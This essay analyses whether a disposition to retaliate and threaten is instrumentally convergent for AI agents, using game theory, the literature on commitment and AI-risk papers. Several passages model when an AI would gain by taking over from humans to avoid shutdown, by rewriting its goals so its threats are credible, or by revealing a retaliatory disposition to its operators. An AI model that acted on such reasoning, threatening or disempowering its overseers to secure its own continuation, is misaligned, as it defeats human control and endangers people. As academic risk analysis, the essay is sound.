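# Whether a disposition to retaliate and make threats is instrumentally convergent for AI agents

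## Threats, retaliation and convergent goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Writers on AI risk have relied on it since the late 2000s because, if it is true, people can predict some of what an advanced AI system will do without knowing its final goals. The standard lists of such means do not include retaliation. Yet people, firms and states put effort into convincing others that they will retaliate, and a capable AI agent might have reason to do the same whatever its goals.

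Suppose an AI agent is using a block of servers for a long computation, and a rival agent, which another company built for another purpose, can seize some of them. After a seizure, the first agent can sabotage the rival's equipment, but doing so uses up more of its own servers and recovers none of the lost ones. A disposition to retaliate is instrumentally convergent if, for most goals one could give the first agent, such as forecasting the weather or calculating digits of pi, it is likely to be the sort of agent that would retaliate anyway.

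### What the convergence thesis claims

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain instrumental goals. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". They include self-improvement, self-protection, guarding one's goals against modification, and acquiring resources. His usual example, which also appears in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that cares only about chess. It can't play chess while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

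The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Some instrumental values are convergent, he wrote, because attaining them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Neither his list nor Omohundro's includes retaliation, though Omohundro mentions retribution in passing as an odd case in which an agent might rewrite its own goals. Bostrom also conceded that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood. Retaliation only arises when there are other agents, so it belongs to the part of the theory that he left unfinished.

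Bostrom's wording conflates the claim that having something would be useful to an agent with the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the two in *Instrumental Divergence*. In his example, being a billionaire would help with most people's ends, but most people do not try to become billionaires because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail. Only the second claim bears on how an AI system will behave. Nearly every agent might be better off if its rivals were sure that it would retaliate, but it does not follow that many agents would find it worth the effort to become retaliatory and convince others that they are.

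Gallow also tested the thesis with decision theory, by imagining a superintelligent agent with desires chosen at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, it is slightly biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that open up more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

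How widely these results apply depends on the assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random. One objection, which Gallow sets aside, is that a system trained for a task is more likely to want that task done than to want some arbitrary thing. The objection seems strong for systems that companies build to do demanding work. Most such work goes better with more computers, so it is reasonable to start from the premise that losing servers would set these agents back.

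### The seizure game

Game theory describes a situation like the one with the servers by listing what each side can do and attaching numbers, called payoffs, to the outcomes. A payoff measures how well an outcome serves that player's own goals, with all costs counted in. Suppose the numbers are these:

| What happens | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival leaves the servers alone | 10 | 0 |
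| The rival seizes some, and the agent lets it pass | 6 | 4 |
| The rival seizes some, and the agent retaliates | 3 | −5 |

The analysis is the same whether the agent's payoff of 10 stands for weather forecasts or digits of pi, but it assumes that servers help with the goal. Any argument from this game that retaliation is convergent therefore relies on the claim that resources are useful for most goals, and cannot be more general than that claim.

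Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give a simple reason to expect that a rival would seize resources if it could. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they modelled an agent that allocates resources across the separate regions of a small universe, only some of which it cares about. They concluded that the agent will generally take whatever adds to its resources, unless its goals give it a specific reason not to, and that it will trade only while trade gains it more than force would. But the regions in their model are passive, so nothing in them anticipates the agent or strikes back. The seizure game adds a second player whose response the first has to take into account.

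The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. The agent decides last. After a seizure, the agent gets 6 if it lets the seizure pass and 3 if it retaliates, so an agent that picks the best act available at each moment lets the seizure pass. A rival that knows this expects 4 from seizing and 0 from staying away, so it seizes, and the agent ends up with 6.

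If the rival instead faces an agent that it knows will retaliate, seizing brings the rival −5 and staying away brings 0, so the rival stays away and the agent keeps its 10. This agent never has to retaliate. It does better than the first agent only because it would have retaliated if the rival had seized, even though, by the agent's own values, retaliating would have been a mistake that lost it 3 units.

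Both results are Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy is a full plan, covering situations that may never arise. In one equilibrium, the rival seizes and the agent does not retaliate. In the other, the agent plans to retaliate and the rival keeps away, so the agent never has to act on its plan and has no reason to drop it. Backward induction rules out the second equilibrium because the agent would abandon its plan if the rival did seize. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this check at every stage "subgame perfect". In the seizure game, the subgame perfect equilibrium is the first one, which is worse for the agent.

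The rival will seldom be certain which kind of agent it faces, so it can decide by expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If it thinks the agent will retaliate with probability *p*, seizing the servers has an expected utility of 4(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 4 − 9*p*. This is negative once *p* passes 4/9, about 44 per cent, so the agent can keep its servers without a perfect reputation for retaliating.

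Retaliation in this example hurts the rival more than the agent (9 units against 3), but the threat could work even if it didn't. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, rejected the idea that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt its target more than the party making it. In a small game he describes, the player who moves first can take a payoff of 2, but settles for 1 once it believes that the other player will otherwise leave it with 0. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result. In the seizure game, if retaliation were certain, reducing the rival's payoff to −1 would protect the servers as well as reducing it to −5. A larger punishment helps when the rival doubts that the agent will retaliate, because a lower probability of retaliation is then enough to deter it.

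### Threats, warnings and offers

In Schelling's definition, to threaten is to assert that, if the other party acts in a certain way, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If one would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggested the word "warning". Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is usually a warning, and telling him that one will shoot is a threat. If sabotage left the agent with 7 instead of 3, announcing it in advance would only tell the rival about the agent's interests. Because sabotage leaves it with 3, the agent would prefer not to carry it out, so the announcement is a threat and the rival has grounds to doubt it. A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener will carry it out if the target does not comply.

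An offer proposes to make the other party better off for complying, and a threat proposes to make it worse off for refusing, so telling them apart requires a baseline. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with what the owner morally owes the slave. For dealings between AI agents, a baseline that needs no moral theory is useful. One candidate is how the target would have fared if the proposer had not been there. By that measure the slave owner is making a threat, since without him there would be no beatings.

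Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence stops another agent from acting by making it expect punishment. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on threats between states, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make another agent act or give something up. The two differ in who has to make the next move. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through, and any collision is then up to them. To make a parked driver move by threatening to ram him, another driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline and some statement of how much compliance is enough. Often the punishment also has to begin before the target gives way, so the threatener must be able to sustain it until then.

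Extortion is compellence that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had not been there. If the agent threatens sabotage to get back the servers the rival took, that is compellence but not extortion, because a rival that complies is no worse off than if it had never met the agent. If the agent uses the same threat to demand the rival's own servers, that is extortion. Real cases will be less clear, and distinguishing extortion from hard bargaining is a separate problem.

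### An act and a disposition

In the seizure game, an act of retaliation brings the agent only losses. A retaliatory disposition is a settled tendency to impose losses on those who harm or defy the agent, even when doing so no longer benefits it. Any argument for retaliation in this game is therefore an argument for the disposition, not the act. Schelling makes the same point about threats in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He argues that making the threat achieves the aim, that carrying it out gains nothing, and that the more certain it is that one would carry it out, the less likely one is to have to.

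Plain defence is also distinct from retaliation in the present sense. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the chess robot example by supposing that the robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot then acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist for good. Removing a continuing danger is in the robot's interest when it acts, so backward induction predicts it even without a disposition to retaliate. It is uncertain whether agents would also punish when punishing protects nothing.

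An agent could come to retaliate reliably in more than one way. It might choose its strategy afresh each time and retaliate whenever doing so serves its goals from then on. Such an agent never retaliates in a single round of the seizure game. It might retaliate if other potential thieves are watching, but then it does so because it expects to benefit. Strictly speaking, it has no disposition to retaliate, even if it behaves like an agent that does.

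An agent might instead bind itself to a policy before its rival moves. Gallow describes a minority view in decision theory, resolute choice, on which a rational agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it even when it no longer maximises expected utility. On the orthodox view, sophisticated choice, the agent reasons by backward induction, predicting what it will want to do later and taking that as given. A sophisticated agent could still precommit by removing or penalising the option of backing down beforehand.

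Alternatively, the agent might have a final preference for punishing. Suppose it valued the rival's loss, for its own sake, at 4 units. Retaliating would then be worth 7 to it and letting the seizure pass would still be worth 6, so it would retaliate and, by backward induction, the rival would stay away. Any value above 3 units would have the same effect. Bostrom allowed for a milder version, in which an agent adopts honouring its commitments as a final goal and lets others verify this. Such preferences may also be hard to fake. Schelling observed that one can pretend to want revenge, but that the option is probably most readily available to those who really do.

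### Three candidates for convergence

People who ask whether AI agents would converge on "making threats" may mean any of three dispositions. The first is defensive retaliation, in which the agent punishes those who take or damage what it already holds, to deter such acts. The seizure game describes this disposition.

Threat refusal is a policy of not giving in to extortion, even when giving in would leave the agent better off on that occasion. Using the same payoffs, suppose the rival demands some servers and threatens to wreck others if the agent refuses. The agent and the rival get 6 and 4 if the agent gives in, 3 and −5 if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, and 10 and 0 if the rival makes no demand. As before, the agent benefits if the rival expects it to accept the 3. But here the agent only has to bear a loss, without punishing anyone, while the rival has to make a credible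 threat to do something that would lose it 5 units and gain it nothing.

An agent that uses extortion makes the demand itself, so it has to compel its target rather than deter it. Its success depends on finding targets that have not adopted threat refusal. Extortion also works poorly when several agents use it. Two agents that each insist on having the other's servers cannot both get what they want, whereas two that only defend their own can, provided they agree on who owns which servers.

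## The argument that retaliation serves almost any goal

The argument goes back at least to 2008, when Omohundro listed exceptions to his claim that AI systems will protect their utility functions. A utility function defines what an agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome. Two of the exceptions are curiosities: a utility function that refers to its own contents, and one so large that the agent would save memory by deleting parts of it. Omohundro found the third more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk. An agent in a conflict could add to its utility function a preference for retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent itself, and let its opponent see the change. In the seizure game, this preference would protect the agent's servers.

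### Changing a goal in order to serve it

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) developed the remark into an account of when an agent would rewrite its own goals. In one example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, wants Alice to play "Nice" rather than "Mean" and threatens to punish her if she plays Mean. As in the seizure game, the threat is not credible, so she plays Mean. If the AGI had visibly given itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, she would have played Nice, and the AGI would have been better off by the standard of its original goals. The same aversion would make it keep a promise to reward her. The example therefore supports a preference for keeping one's word, including threats, which is broader than a preference for revenge.

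Miller and colleagues set out three conditions for such a change. The agent must expect to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it adopts the new one. It must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An agent can adopt new behaviour without changing its goal, but changing the goal can still help because other agents sometimes react to the goal itself. In the paper's extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot his victim unless the victim comes to want something else. Pretending won't help, so the victim's best option is to acquire the new desire.

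This clashes with goal preservation, which is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of convergent goals. But both conclusions come from the same test. An agent that wants paperclips will judge any proposed goal by how many paperclips adopting it would lead to. Keeping its present goal usually leads to the most, but when others respond to what the agent wants, a slightly different goal can lead to more. Miller and colleagues prefer to treat this as a problem for a strong form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If every sufficiently intelligent agent in a dangerous environment would give itself similar new goals, then intelligence and goals do not vary independently in that environment.

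The agent still takes a risk by changing its goal, because it will judge the next change by the new one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. The extra thumbtacks make this worth accepting under their shared goal, so an agent that began by wanting only paperclips ends up wanting to get rid of them. It could have prevented this by ruling out from the start any later change that its original goal would condemn, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it. An agent that gives itself a desire for revenge runs a similar risk, since it may later approve changes that bring more punishment and fewer paperclips.

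### The six premises

Written out in full, the case for convergence has six premises:

1. Other agents can interfere with the agent, and they respond to incentives.
2. Deterring them costs less than disarming them, evading them or paying them off.
3. They will not believe a threat that would not be worth carrying out, unless the agent is disposed to carry it out anyway.
4. The agent can acquire that disposition.
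5. Other agents can detect it.
6. The gains from deterrence exceed the cost of carrying out threats that failed to deter and of punishing by mistake.

None of the premises refers to the agent's final goals, so if they hold widely, the disposition is instrumentally convergent. Premise 3 follows from the backward induction in the seizure game. Premises 4 and 5, about self-binding and transparency, are contentious. But even an agent that could freely bind itself to retaliate, and let its rivals see that it had, would gain from doing so only if the other premises also held, meaning that it had someone to deter, had no easier way to protect itself, and would lose less with the disposition than without it.

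### Having someone to deter

Whether an agent has anyone to deter depends on its power relative to its neighbours. Miller and colleagues think that an AGI that quickly became by far the most powerful agent around, and did not need to worry about how others treated it, would probably leave its utility function alone. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power. Models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, he argues, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. A vengeful disposition would not help the ants either. The argument for retaliation therefore fails for agents too strong to need deterrence and for agents too weak to hurt anyone.

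The argument applies best where a few other agents are powerful enough to matter. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI in that situation to make some changes to its utility function, and the more intelligent it is, the better it will understand which changes would benefit it.

Miller and colleagues also describe a "hyper-competitive" environment, in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and nobody coordinates to limit the competition. In their example, each AGI meets another at random every day, and gains more from these meetings the more of its utility function it devotes to influencing others. AGIs that devote less die out, so the survivors end up caring about little besides influencing others. The paper compares this to a starving city in which a wizard offers to save the 70 per cent of people who mutilate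 themselves most. Nearly everyone who doesn't accept death ends up mutilated almost to the point of death.

This is the strongest pressure towards convergence in their paper, but it need not favour retaliation. They stress that convergence on a single utility function is only a possibility, and give an example in which it fails. If aggressive AGIs get their way against passive ones but waste resources fighting each other, the population settles into a mixture of the two. A disposition's usefulness to an agent then depends on how many others already have it.

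Premise 1 also requires the others to respond to incentives. Threats cannot deter a flood or a failing disk, and they may not work on people who doubt that an AI system can make them. Goldstein expects many humans to assume that AI systems will always be docile. These people would in effect put their chance of winning a conflict at 100 per cent, and would not see AI systems as parties they could bargain with. An agent's disposition to retaliate would have no effect on them until the agent had punished someone.

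### Cheaper ways to keep the servers

The seizure game makes deterrence look better than it often is, because the agent's only alternative is to accept the loss. If the agent could instead use 1 unit to install a lock on its servers that always worked, it would keep 9. A retaliatory agent gets 10 when deterrence works and 3 when it fails, so it would average more than 9 only if it deterred more than six in seven of the rivals that would otherwise seize servers. Software agents may often be able to protect themselves with similarly little effort, by keeping copies of themselves and their work elsewhere. An agent with an owner can also leave its defence to the owner and the courts. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they can trade with humans and both sides have more to lose from fighting. Agents with such rights would have less need to punish anyone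 themselves.

Making a deal is another alternative. Goldstein analyses deals with the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides, A and B, dispute a stock of resources of size 1. Fighting destroys a share *d*, and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability *p*, so A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal leaves a surplus of *d* to share. If the odds are even and fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.4 from war. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better than war for both.

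In this model, A can usually get at least 0.4, its expected payoff from fighting, without a retaliatory disposition. If B offers only 0.3, A would do better by fighting, so A's announcement that it will fight is a warning in Schelling's sense, and B should believe it. The disposition makes a difference only above 0.4. If A is disposed to fight rather than accept less than 0.55, B does better to concede and keep 0.45, because B also expects only 0.4 from fighting. A can gain at most the surplus *d* that fighting would destroy, here 0.2, so the disposition is of little use when that surplus is small. B can also try the same thing.

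Goldstein's main point, though, is that deals between humans and AI systems are especially likely to fail. One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, their estimates must differ by more than 25 percentage points to rule out every deal. For example, if A puts its own chance of winning at 65 per cent and B puts A's chance at 35 per cent, each expects to get 52 per cent of the original resources from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks large disagreements are likely because nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

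This supports premise 2 less than it might seem to, because a rival that underestimates the agent's chances in a fight will probably also underestimate the damage the agent could do in revenge. The rival's ignorance would then prevent deterrence as well as deals, so a retaliatory agent would have to carry out its threats more often.

### Agents that others can shut down

Deterrence works only if the agent could still retaliate after an attack, and shutting an agent down normally prevents that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker in a nuclear standoff must stand to gain before a first strike makes sense. Suppose the attacker would lose 100 in a counterattack, and ignore any loss from the strike itself. If the strike has a probability π of destroying the victim's ability to hit back, the threshold is 100(1 − π)/π. With a 10 per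 cent chance of success, the attacker would have to gain more than 900. At 50 per cent the threshold falls to 100, and at 90 per cent to about 11. The paper argues that the loser of a race to build AGI would have no credible way to strike back, so deterrence would fail. An agent whose operators can cut its power has the same problem, unless it has arranged for retaliation to happen after it is shut down.

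An agent that is growing stronger runs a greater risk of being attacked first. In Goldstein's account, a declining power may attack because it can't trust a rising one to keep today's bargain once the balance of power has changed. His example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. He expects the capabilities of AI systems to keep rising, sometimes in sudden jumps, and sudden shifts are the most dangerous kind. Some compromises would also shift the balance. An AI system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and humans who let it improve itself become relatively weaker. If a rising agent reveals that it will punish interference, it gives its operators another reason to interfere before it is strong enough to punish them.

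In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when an AI agent would gain by ending human control, which amounts to disarming humans instead of deterring them. The agent earns 1 unit of reward at each time step, and humans shut it down with probability *p* per step. It values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. Cooperating for as long as humans allow is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). Taking over immediately is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*, where *C* is the reward the agent loses by taking over.

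For an agent with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a small but lasting risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it would give up at most about 3.7 steps' worth. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, it would not take over even if *C* were zero.

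Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead left the agent with nothing, the patient agent would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before trying became the better choice, even if the attempt had no other drawback. This fits Shulman's suggestion in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that AI systems unsure of winning have less motive for conflict.

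Saklakov then lets the humans respond. If both sides know that the agent would lose nothing by a takeover, the humans do best to shut it down first and the agent does best to fight, so peace is not an equilibrium. If the agent would lose by fighting, mutual trust can be an equilibrium. A disposition to punish only attackers does not directly change this condition, because it does not increase what the agent gains from a takeover. But humans may not be able to tell an agent with this disposition from one that would strike first. Saklakov accepts that humans might pre-emptively shut down even an agent with no wish to fight if they suspected that it had one.

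The same formula shows roughly what an agent could gain or lose by revealing a disposition to retaliate. If the revelation halved the patient agent's 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the value of cooperating would rise from about 50 to 67. If it alarmed the operators and doubled the risk, the value would fall to about 34. The possible gain and loss are almost equal, so revealing the disposition is a good idea only if it is more likely to restrain the operators than to alarm them. Alarm seems more likely when the operators would lose little by switching the agent off.

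### When the disposition pays

Suppose now that the agent does have rivals of similar strength and has no cheap lock. An agent that lets seizures pass gets 6 from each rival that would seize its servers. A retaliatory agent that deters a share *q* of these rivals gets 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) on average, or 3 + 7*q*. This is more than 6 once *q* is greater than 3/7, so the agent has to deter about 43 per cent of would-be seizers. (The figure of 4/9 worked out earlier was the probability of retaliation that would deter a single rival.)

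That calculation covers only rivals that would otherwise attack. The agent will also meet rivals that would have left it alone, and it will sometimes punish one of them because it mistakes an accident for a seizure or blames the wrong party. Suppose that one rival in five is hostile and that the disposition deters 80 per cent of the hostile ones. Against a hostile rival, the retaliatory agent averages 8.6, which is 2.6 more than it would get by letting seizures pass. Averaged over all rivals, the gain is 0.52 per encounter. The agent loses 3 each time it punishes a rival, whether or not the rival is guilty. Four rivals in five are innocent, so if the agent punishes a share *m* of them, it loses an average of 2.4*m* per encounter through mistakes. These losses cancel the gain when *m* reaches about 22 per cent.

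An agent that made so many mistakes would be a poor judge, so in these conditions the disposition seems a fairly safe investment. The result depends heavily on how common hostile rivals are, though:

| Share of rivals that are hostile | Share of innocent rivals the agent can punish before it loses by the disposition |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 5 | 22% |
| 1 in 20 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% |

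Even a careful agent could therefore lose by being retaliatory in a mostly peaceful environment. Weaker deterrence also leaves less room for error. If one rival in five is hostile and the agent deters only half of the hostile ones, being retaliatory leaves it worse off if it punishes more than about 4 per cent of innocent rivals.

Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because a rival that may be sabotaged even if it behaves well has less reason to behave well. The rival loses 9 units if it is sabotaged, whether or not it has seized anything, and gains 4 by seizing servers. It will therefore hold back only if seizing them raises its risk of punishment by more than 4/9, or about 44 percentage points. If the agent never punished innocent rivals, hostile ones would have to believe that it would punish at least 44 per cent of seizures. If it punishes 22 per cent of innocent rivals, that figure rises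 to 66 per cent.

The punisher's loss of 3 per punishment may also be too low, because it leaves out the harm done if the punished party hits back. Goldstein argues that focal points help humans limit their wars. These are conspicuous stopping places, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, that each side can expect the other to respect. An AI system may have no cities or civilians, so when it retaliates, neither side may be able to say what would count as an equal response. Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they keep the war limited and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side goes to total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. Retaliation that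 looks excessive could easily push that estimate below 50 per cent.

Acquiring and keeping the disposition also takes resources. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent which has changed its goals has reason to worry that its earlier self planted a hidden mechanism to change them back. It will spend resources looking for one, and other agents will trust the change less because they have the same worry. In the example with one hostile rival in five, these losses must be subtracted from a gain of 0.52 per encounter, so an agent that expects few encounters may not find the change worthwhile.

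Whatever the agent's final goal, these figures depend on how many of its neighbours are hostile, how well it can identify them, and what else it could do to protect itself. Bostrom's definition requires a convergent instrumental goal to be useful across a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and retaliation meets the first requirement much better than the second. Having more servers, by contrast, helps most agents whether or not their neighbours are hostile.

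### Agents that do not simply maximise outcomes

The argument so far assumes an agent that compares outcomes and does whatever leads to the best one. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?*, asks whether convergence also applies to agents that try to embody certain traits. Such an agent can still plan, but its planning serves the trait. To be a good friend, for example, it might have to organise a birthday party and work out how to make it a success. MacDermott grants that an AI system that maximised something slightly different from human flourishing might find it best to take over the world first, but he asks whether there is any reason to expect the same of a system that was meant to be a loyal friend and turned out slightly wrong.

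One commenter replied to the post that power helps with virtue too, since an agent that valued equal partnership could gather a great deal of power and use it to impose equality on everyone. MacDermott answered by distinguishing an agent that works now to embody its virtue more fully later from one that just acts on the virtue in the present, and he thought both were conceivable. A commenter on a later copy of the discussion, *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?*, argued that instrumental convergence still applies to such agents, though perhaps less strongly.

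Short horizons weaken the argument in a similar way. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent child who wants only to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes. The child would not use that time to conquer the world, and would have just as little reason to build a reputation for vengeance.

An agent that works to embody its virtue in the future needs resources and security to do so, so the six premises apply to it much as they do to a paperclip maximiser. An agent that simply acts on its traits would not become retaliatory merely because retaliation was useful. But if training had made it vengeful or given it a strict sense of honour, it could make credible threats without rewriting its goals, because it would punish without considering whether doing so was still worthwhile. Predicting whether such an agent would retaliate requires knowing what its training rewarded.

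## Whether an agent can bind itself to a costly threat

An agent that doesn't value revenge, but would gain if its rivals thought it did, must change itself or its situation before they act, because otherwise they won't believe its threats (premise 3). By premise 4, it can make this change. The obvious way is to remove its own options. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether simply deciding in advance to retaliate would be enough.

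### Removing the option to back down

Schelling discussed several devices that make a threat credible by removing the threatener's other options. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. In the seizure game, the agent would do the equivalent by removing its option to let the seizure pass. Retaliating would still leave it with a payoff of only 3, but it would have no better option, and a rival that knew this would not attempt the seizure.

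An agent can delegate the decision to retaliate, which leaves both outcomes possible but takes the choice away from the agent. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) mentions two kinds of delegate, people known to be eager to punish the offence and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. A delegate with the same payoffs as the agent would be useless, since it would have the same reasons not to retaliate for the seizure.

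In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, only the other driver can prevent a crash. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. This danger becomes serious when many agents race to commit first.

An agent can also bind itself by penalising backing down. Suppose the agent deposits 4 units with a third party, which keeps them if a seizure goes unpunished. Letting a seizure pass would then leave the agent with 2, while retaliating would leave it with 3, so it prefers to retaliate. But the third party gets nothing if the agent retaliates, so after a seizure it might agree to keep 1 unit and return the rest. The agent would then have 5 if it let the seizure pass, and would no longer have a reason to retaliate. A rival that foresaw this bargain would seize the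 servers, so the penalty works only if nobody can renegotiate it.

The commitment does not have to be complete. Schelling also wrote about threats that leave something to chance. If the agent installed a device that retaliated after half of all seizures, the rival's expected payoff from seizing would be 4 − 9 × 0.5 = −0.5, so it would not seize. If the rival seized anyway, the agent would average 4.5 instead of the 3 it would get by always retaliating.

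An agent with a reliable device of this kind satisfies premise 4 without changing its goals or its idea of what is rational. Much depends on whether an agent can do the same without a device, by its own decision alone.

### Making up one's mind

The question arose in nuclear strategy. Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes an influential school of the 1950s that accepted that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but thought that seriously threatening one could be entirely rational.

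Kavka described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions: it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, a rational and morally good agent can't form that intention, and such an agent may therefore have a duty to corrupt itself.

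Kavka's reason for the second conclusion applies equally to self-interest. An agent can rationally intend to do something only if it is moved by what it takes to be reasons for doing it. Here the agent has excellent reasons to have the intention but none to act on it. It can pledge to retaliate, but it knows that it will have conclusive reasons not to when the time comes. It can still start a process that will change its values, as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Kavka counted this altered future self as a third kind of delegate, alongside the eager avenger and the machine.

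Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 isolates the difficulty of intending to do something you will have no reason to do. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You do not have to drink it, and you will be paid before the time comes to drink. By then, drinking would only make you ill. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink.

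David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that you can intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it would be rational. He imagines that you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth that would deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would accept a miserable night as well as a day's illness for a million dollars. He argues that it must then be rational to get the million without the miserable night, by deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it. In his view, we should judge whole ways of deliberating by how well an agent's life goes if it uses them, and an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it.

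Gauthier had applied this idea to deterrence in a 1984 paper, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a plan to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when the plan calls for it. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning sensible only where precommitments ensure that the retaliator will carry out its threats, but Gauthier had hoped to do without such devices.

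David Lewis (1984) argued in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that even if an agent should form the intention to retaliate, it doesn't follow that it should retaliate. These are two different actions, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. An agent may have to form the intention, knowing that this might cause it to retaliate when it shouldn't. Derek Parfit took a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the term "rational irrationality". In his example, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him so irrational that threats can't influence him. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

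Gauthier objects that such views require a rational agent to outwit its own rationality. That may be a good reason to want a different theory of rationality, but it is weak evidence about what an agent will do. Duncan MacIntosh (1991) points out in *Retaliation Rationalized* that we cannot infer that retaliation is rational from the fact that its being rational would be useful. Lewis seems to be right that the two actions need separate assessments. An agent that assesses each action by its future consequences will not retaliate for the seizure, whatever it resolved beforehand.

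### What to do after the threat has failed

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn part of his argument and proposed that an agent should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. So does keeping a farmer's promise to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own, if both do better than they would alone. Carrying out a single failed threat does not pass, because in the seizure game an agent that retaliates ends up with 3, and it would have had 6 if it had never threatened anyone.

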